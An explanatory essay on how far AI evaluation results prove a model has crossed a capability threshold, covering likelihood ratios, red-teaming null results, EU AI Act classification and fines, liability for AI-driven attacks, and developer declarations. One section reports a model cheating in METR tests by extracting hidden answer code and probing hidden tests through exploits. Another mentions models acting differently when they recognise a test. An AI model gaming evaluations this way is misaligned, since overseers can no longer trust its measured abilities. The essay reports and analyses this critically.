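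An evaluation result can mislead if the test has leaked into the model's training data. Yu and colleagues note that developers train models on so much of the internet that a model may already have seen questions its testers meant to hold back. It can then answer questions it could not have worked out. More trials do not help, because the model can repeat a memorised answer every time. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* suggests that developers keep test data out of training, partly by looking for "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text that mark a document as test material.

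The test itself can also be faulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Seven of the tests had flawed tasks, and agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline booking tasks. The likelihood ratio of a pass on those tasks is therefore at most 1/0.38, which means an agent that can book flights is at most about 2.6 times as likely to pass as one that does nothing.

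Cheating was the main problem when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns readers not to confuse this with how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day.

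METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. Sol's result depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

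| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (95 per cent interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

If a policy required extra measures at a horizon of, say, 40 hours, the model would be below the threshold under the usual method and above it under the other two.

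None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving problems that it avoided. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. The cheating may also be evidence of skill at cyberattacks, because finding and exploiting weaknesses in a test environment takes some of the skills that cyberattack tests measure.

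METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are Sol's own results, but the trend is only a base rate, and Mythos Preview had recently departed from a trend. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

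Even a genuine success in a test may not carry over to the real world. The simulated networks used to test Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

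### Failures with another explanation

In the example of 33 successes in 60 trials, a failure counted as much as a success because the threshold was a success rate under fixed conditions. But most people who worry about dangerous abilities want to know what a model could do for a determined attacker. Failures are much weaker evidence on that question, because the testers may not have brought out what the model can do.

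Stopping a model too soon is a simple form of weak elicitation. Models work in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its shorter cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about two hours to 14 hours. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. More tokens do not help with every kind of task, however. On a set of healthcare tasks, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit.

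Suppose a model with the ability to take over a network succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and a model without it succeeds in 1 of 1,000, perhaps because of a scoring error. A single success has a likelihood ratio of 300 (0.3/0.001). A single failure has a ratio of about 0.7, so it is hardly evidence against the ability. Ten failures in a row have a combined ratio of about 0.03, which is fairly strong evidence against it.

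AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with a token limit below 30 million. If testers set the limit at 10 million, a model will fail every time, whether or not it has the ability to complete the task. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even 1,000 failures are no evidence that the model lacks the ability. More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they do not correct for a limit that is too low in every trial.

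A model can also fail for a reason unrelated to the ability in question. Cooling Tower was meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office systems that came first. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it never reached them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which can make a low or high score misleading.

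### When nothing harmful happens

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out whether it will do something harmful, often with prompts designed to provoke a harmful answer. Developers sometimes cite the absence of harmful answers in these tests as evidence that a model is safe. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur, who works for the research arm of the security company APIsec, calculated how strong that evidence is.

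Suppose that a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. One hypothesis is that it gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and the other is that it does so for one in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, 520 harmless answers lower the probability of the higher one only from 0.5 to 0.44. Even at the higher rate, the model has about a 59 per cent chance of answering all 520 prompts harmlessly. A single harmful answer among the 520 would have a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and would raise the probability of the higher rate to 0.61. For harms this rare, one harmful answer is therefore stronger evidence than none. To make the higher rate ten times less likely relative to the lower one, testers would need about 4,600 harmless answers in a row.

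When harm is more common, the comparison reverses. If the test is between rates of one harmful answer in 100 and one in 200, 520 harmless answers have a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is good evidence for the lower rate. Even one harmful answer among the 520 would favour the lower rate, since the higher rate would produce about five on average. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless. With 95 per cent confidence, 520 harmless answers rule out a rate above 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. This limit is useful if the harm is an insult, but much less useful if the harm is instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

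These calculations concern how often a model causes harm, not whether its abilities cross a given threshold. A model that could help design a weapon may refuse almost every request to do so, and its harm rate would then be low despite the dangerous ability. A long run of refusals is therefore little evidence of whether a model has that ability, but one correct and detailed answer may be enough to establish it if testers can reproduce the result.

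A null result is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable if the testers' method would probably have worked on a dangerous one. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled team gets harmful output from a dangerous model in 90 per cent of its campaigns and from an acceptable one in 10 per cent. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. With a fixed list of prompts, about 4,400 harmless answers would be needed to provide as much evidence about the rarer harm. But if the team succeeds against acceptable models 85 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.67, and a failed campaign is much weaker evidence. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the team chooses each prompt based on earlier answers.

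Testers can check their method by trying it on a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether a campaign failed because the model is harmless or because the test is ineffective.

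## Whether evaluation statistics could establish that a model crossed a threshold

How much proof a finding needs depends partly on what people will do because of it. Courts require more proof to imprison someone than to award damages. People may have at least four reasons for wanting to know what an AI model can do, and evidence that is strong enough for one purpose may be too weak for another.

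| Decision | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator classifies a model | The model is among the most capable | The provider must test it and reduce its risks |
| A regulator fines a provider | The provider broke a rule, intentionally or negligently | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| A court holds a developer liable for an injury | The developer's model caused that injury | Damages |
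| A developer applies its own policy | The model meets, or might meet, the policy's definition | Stronger safeguards, and perhaps a later release |

The details of the first two rows come from the European Union's AI Act, in which a provider is roughly a company that puts a model on the European market.

### Classification by training compute

The Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission could test a model for these capabilities. Under Article 51, a model is also presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), unless its provider shows otherwise.

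This is an inference from a base rate, since large training runs usually produce capable models. A court that followed *Smith* might well refuse to draw it, but here the legislators authorised it in advance. Iowa's supreme court similarly thought that if drug companies were to pay damages in proportion to market share, a legislature should authorise it.

The Act doesn't state what share of models above the line have these capabilities, and the share probably changes. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model that once met it can later fall short even though its training compute stays the same. Suppose 30 models have passed 10^25 operations and only 12 still match the leaders. A model picked at random from the 30 then has a 0.4 probability of matching the leaders, but the presumption covers all 30. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when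 it no longer reflects the state of the art.

The provider can contest the classification. *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the argument if the provider does not substantiate it well enough.

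The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how it would assess such arguments. They are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider can submit test results and details of how it built the model, but it cannot rely on its safeguards, which may stop a model from using an ability but do not remove the ability.

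Companies plan their training runs in advance, so a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when nobody can test the finished model. The provider may then reply with forecasts of the model's test results, based on how performance has grown with scale. The Commission and the provider would both be relying on results from other training runs.

The usual objections to statistical verdicts are weaker here than in Blue Bus. The provider decides how much compute to use, knows the rule beforehand and has access to the model, so it can produce better evidence if the presumption is wrong. The two possible mistakes also differ in seriousness. If leaving a dangerous model untested is four times as bad as testing a harmless one, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 0.2, so even a probability of 0.4 is enough.

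The presumption creates a poor incentive, because a provider can avoid it by keeping its training run just below 10^25 operations, however capable the model is. The European Commission can respond by designating a smaller model individually, and it lists capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria. Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, a scientific panel may alert the Commission's AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for classification. Suspicion is a low standard, but at this stage it only prompts an investigation.

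### A fine when nine in ten comparable models crossed

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, supplied misleading information or refused access to a model. The article does not specify how probable the breach must be. It also does not make having a dangerous model an offence in itself, so proof that a model crossed a threshold would be only part of the case.

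In a hypothetical case, a provider ignored duties that would apply if its model had crossed a certain capability line. The AI Office knows only that 90 per cent of comparable models crossed it. The table compares this evidence with the earlier example, in which the model itself succeeded in 33 of 60 trials and the line was a 50 per cent success rate. The table assumes that the provider was at least negligent if its model crossed the line.

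| View | Only the 90 per cent figure | Only the 33 successes in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | Fine if the threshold is below 0.90 | Fine if the threshold is below 0.78 |
| Missing evidence | No fine while the AI Office could still test the model | No fine while it could easily run more trials |
| Causal connection | No fine, unless training that the models share explains the ability | Fine possible, because the ability explains the successes |
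| More plausible story | Fine possible if the provider can reply only that its model may be an exception | Fine possible if the provider has no better explanation of the successes |
| Sensitivity | No fine | Fine possible if a model below the line would have scored lower |
| Normic support | No fine | No fine, because chance could explain the score |
| Incentives | No fine, because keeping the model below the line would not have helped | Fine possible |
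| Fairness to innocent providers | Some objection, because an innocent provider faces a higher risk than others | Little objection |

A legal probabilist who thought a wrongful fine four times as bad as a missed one would set the threshold for liability at a probability of 0.8. If she had only one kind of evidence, she would fine the provider on the base rate but not on the model's own results. Most of the other views lead to the opposite decision. In practice she would avoid the problem by combining the two kinds of evidence.

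The results lack normic support even though the trials tested this very model. A model with a true success rate of 49 per cent has about a one in five chance of succeeding at least 33 times in 60, and nobody would look for a special explanation if it did. With 330 successes in 600 trials, the chance falls to about one in 500, but Smith's view of lotteries suggests that this would not change his answer. His condition is better suited to a threshold such as whether a model can take over a certain network at all, because a model without that ability would succeed only if something unusual had happened, such as a leak of the solution.

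The AI Office would also have to defend its choice of comparable models. Perhaps 90 per cent of models with similar training compute crossed the threshold, but only 40 per cent of those whose developers had removed material about cyber attacks from the training data. If the provider also removed such material, the lower figure seems the better guide.

The assumption about negligence also matters. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the model crossed the threshold and, given that it did, a 60 per cent chance that the provider was at least negligent, the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. A case that looked strong on the first figure alone is therefore barely more likely than not once negligence is included.

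The 90 per cent figure may, however, be better evidence that a provider was careless than that its model crossed the threshold. A provider that knew the figure and never tested its model took an obvious risk, even if its model turned out to be an exception. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues explain in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) that Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing. If a model already belonged to that class, the Commission could fine its provider for failing to test it, and would not have to prove what the model could do.

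### The regulator's power to find out

The missing-evidence argument is much stronger against the AI Office than it was against Mrs Brown, because the Office can test the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand documents and information as the foundation of enforcement. Under *Article 92*, if that information is not enough to assess whether a provider complied, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel.

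The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, hosting infrastructure and weights (the numbers set by training). It can seek the same access as the provider's employees and require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests. It can also appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

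Access to the weights would make a model's failure on a test more informative, because testers who can train a model further are more likely to bring out an ability than testers who can only prompt it. Switching off the logs would stop the provider from learning the testers' questions and preparing the next version for them. Neither measure guarantees that testers will elicit the model's abilities well.

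Because the AI Office has these powers, a case that rests only on the base rate is suspicious. Suppose the Office tested the model but did not report the results. If the model had crossed the threshold, the Office would have had good results to cite nine times out of ten, and would otherwise have relied on the base rate alone. If the model had not crossed it, the Office would always have relied on the base rate alone. The missing results therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which reduces the odds that the model crossed from 9:1 to 0.9:1, and the probability from 0.90 to 0.47.

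If the AI Office never ran a test, the lack of test results is not evidence about the model, and the probability stays at 0.90. But the Office has still asked for a fine without running a test that the law allows it to run. Posner's objection to spending public money on a plaintiff who has not investigated applies here too.

A provider might also refuse to cooperate. The Commission could treat the refusal as a sign that the model crossed the threshold, but it would be simpler to fine the provider under Article 101 for refusing access, which requires proving only the refusal and the provider's fault. The Commission can also act before the facts are settled if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. The 2026 regulation then lets it keep a model off the market on a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning one that appears justified at first sight.

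Providers have some protection against a fine based on a bad statistic. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and outside lawyers and experts acting for it can usually see the full file. The provider could use these rights to challenge the choice of comparable models or the scoring of a test. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

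Even good tests cannot settle a case unless the regulator has decided what result counts. Levy and Perl propose that the regulator first set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies, and that testers then calculate an upper limit on the system's actual rate. They borrow the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Their method measures random failures, not what a determined attacker could achieve. Dangerous capabilities would therefore need a different kind of test, but the regulator could still set the standard before testing begins.

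Without a decision about which summary of the test results counts, the provider and the regulator can each choose the one that suits them. Emmerson and colleagues tested how safely 18 models behaved on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, varying the wording and setting of each item. Safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted only the worst response to each item than when they averaged over all the variations. A model could therefore pass on its average and fail on its worst responses on the same tests. Emmerson and colleagues do not offer their scores as a complete measure of legal compliance.

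### An attack by an unidentified model

A court that decides who should pay for an injury has to determine what caused it, and proof that a model crossed a threshold cannot establish the cause. A model that can break into a hospital's network may have had nothing to do with a particular break-in.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and deletes its records. Nobody knows which model was running it, but provider A serves 80 per cent of the people who use such models and provider B serves the rest. The hospital sues A on that figure alone. The case raises the same problem as Blue Bus, and on the reasoning in *Smith* the hospital would probably lose.

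A provider's share of users is also weaker evidence that it was responsible than a company's share of buses. Suppose that equal proportions of each provider's users try to attack hospitals, but A's safeguards stop nine attacks in ten while B's stop half. Of every 100 attempts, 80 use A's model and eight of those succeed, while 20 use B's and ten of those succeed. The probability that A's model was responsible for a successful attack is therefore 8 in 18, or 0.44. Making the largest provider pay would penalise the company with the better safeguards. Dividing damages by market share would also charge A too much, a problem that did not arise in the same way for the DES manufacturers because they had all sold the same drug.

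Evaluation results could help identify which model was used. If B's model completes this kind of attack in 60 per cent of simulated attempts and A's in 5 per cent, a successful attack is 12 times as likely with B's model. Given A's original 80 per cent share, and leaving the safeguards aside, the odds that the attack came from A's model fall from 4:1 to 1:3. Like Ross's tyre marks, the results connect the companies with something the attack revealed. They would not help identify the model if the two were equally capable.

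The best evidence would usually be the providers' logs, which might show whether either model connected to the hospital's network that night. Mrs Brown might have found a passenger or a dented bus herself, but the hospital cannot search A's servers. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes of this kind in lawsuits about AI and other automated systems. It finds that one side often controls the models, data, documents and logs, as well as the expertise, computing power and infrastructure needed to use them. It also describes a "Catch-22" in which claimants cannot justify a request for evidence unless they already have some of it.

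Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court refused to let a criminal defendant examine its source code, partly because the developer had published descriptions of the method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court allowed it. The developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported the program, and an audit of a similar program had found a flaw that a description of the method could not have revealed. Courts refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code in 21 of the 24 cases in which a party asked for it.

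Cen and colleagues also discuss *State v. Loomis* (2016), which has more to do with frequencies. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program, when sentencing a man who could not examine how the program calculated it. The court required future reports to warn judges that such scores rest on data about groups. Cen and colleagues point out that the warning gave defendants no way to find out whether the problem affected their own scores.

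In the hospital's case, A could object that only its market share suggests its model was involved. That objection may defeat the claim for damages, but it is a poor reason to keep A's logs secret. If there is an 80 per cent chance that A's model carried out the attack, searching them is likely to be worthwhile. A bare statistic can therefore justify a court order to look for better evidence, even if it is not enough for a verdict.

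Cen and colleagues suggest that courts should weigh such requests by their relevance, proportionality and necessity, and consider whether another kind of access would provide the same information. For example, an independent expert could search A's logs for the hospital's network address, which would protect the privacy of A's other users. The hospital would also want B's logs. These will be harder to get if it has sued only A, because courts give companies outside a lawsuit more protection against demands for evidence.

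If A refuses to search, the court can draw an inference from the refusal. Suppose that a responsible provider would refuse 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 40 per cent of the time, because innocent companies also have trade secrets and customers' privacy to protect. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds that A is responsible from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89. If A deletes all its logs after 30 days whatever they contain, their absence has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way, although a court might still criticise the policy. If someone ran the model on their own computers, the provider may never have had any logs.

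### "Cannot rule out" and "now believe"

Developers judge what their models can do more often than courts or regulators have to, and they often act before they are sure. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how much a finding can change in less than four weeks.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI based its statement on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter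 security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its evidence as preliminary and wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, it had written in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and named it as the first model to do so.

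The later announcement rests on better evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that OpenAI describes as previously unknown. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

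These successes are much harder to explain away than a high score. Astra could not have memorised an attack on a flaw that nobody had reported, and a working attack shows that the model has the ability. OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers, who can check them independently. This is the kind of trace evidence that Thomson and Smith want, and its strength does not depend on many trials.

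The evidence still does not match the definition exactly. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the announcement describes one browser, one operating system and the V8 tests. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", while the announcement describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which might allow for some help. OpenAI may have had further results that filled these gaps. A company applying its own policy can reasonably use its judgement, but a regulator seeking a fine would have to show, with evidence the provider could challenge, that the model met each part of the definition.

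The designation also does not show what the public version of Astra would do. The V8 results came from a version with the wider access OpenAI gives to people defending computer systems. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards. If someone blamed Astra for an attack, a court would need to know which version the attacker had used and whether its safeguards had failed.

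Anthropic's policy on chemical and biological weapons has two thresholds. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make and use known weapons. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic assesses whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

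Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was released alongside Mythos 5. The comparison is reassuring, but it is partly evidence about a different model. A model can be weaker overall and still be better at biology, so the comparison cannot replace tests of the dangerous ability itself.

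MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's later judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May 2026, when it added one on designing RNA sequences. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with other organisations, expand the tests that people run, and commission independent risk assessments. Better tests would give stronger support to a finding that a model has not crossed CB-2.

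"Cannot rule out" and "does not cross" can describe the same evidence. A developer that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model has crossed a threshold can truthfully report that the model has probably not crossed it, and also that it cannot rule out a crossing. Whether the developer should add safeguards depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 19 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of a crossing is above 5 per cent. At 30 per cent it should therefore add them, even though a court that required a probability above 50 per cent would not find that the model had crossed.

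Anthropic had acted on this kind of reasoning the year before. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons at the level its policy called ASL-3, so it released the model with the safeguards for that level. That decision could have been right even if Opus 4 lacked the ability, just as it can be right to evacuate a building when the alarm turns out to be false.

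A precautionary finding therefore does not prove that a model crossed a threshold, although a regulator could properly treat it as a reason to test the model. If courts or regulators treated it as an admission, developers would have a reason to stop looking for dangerous abilities, or to report only that they had found no conclusive evidence of them. A statement like OpenAI's of 1 September deserves more weight because the company asserted that its model met the definition and described successes that others could check.
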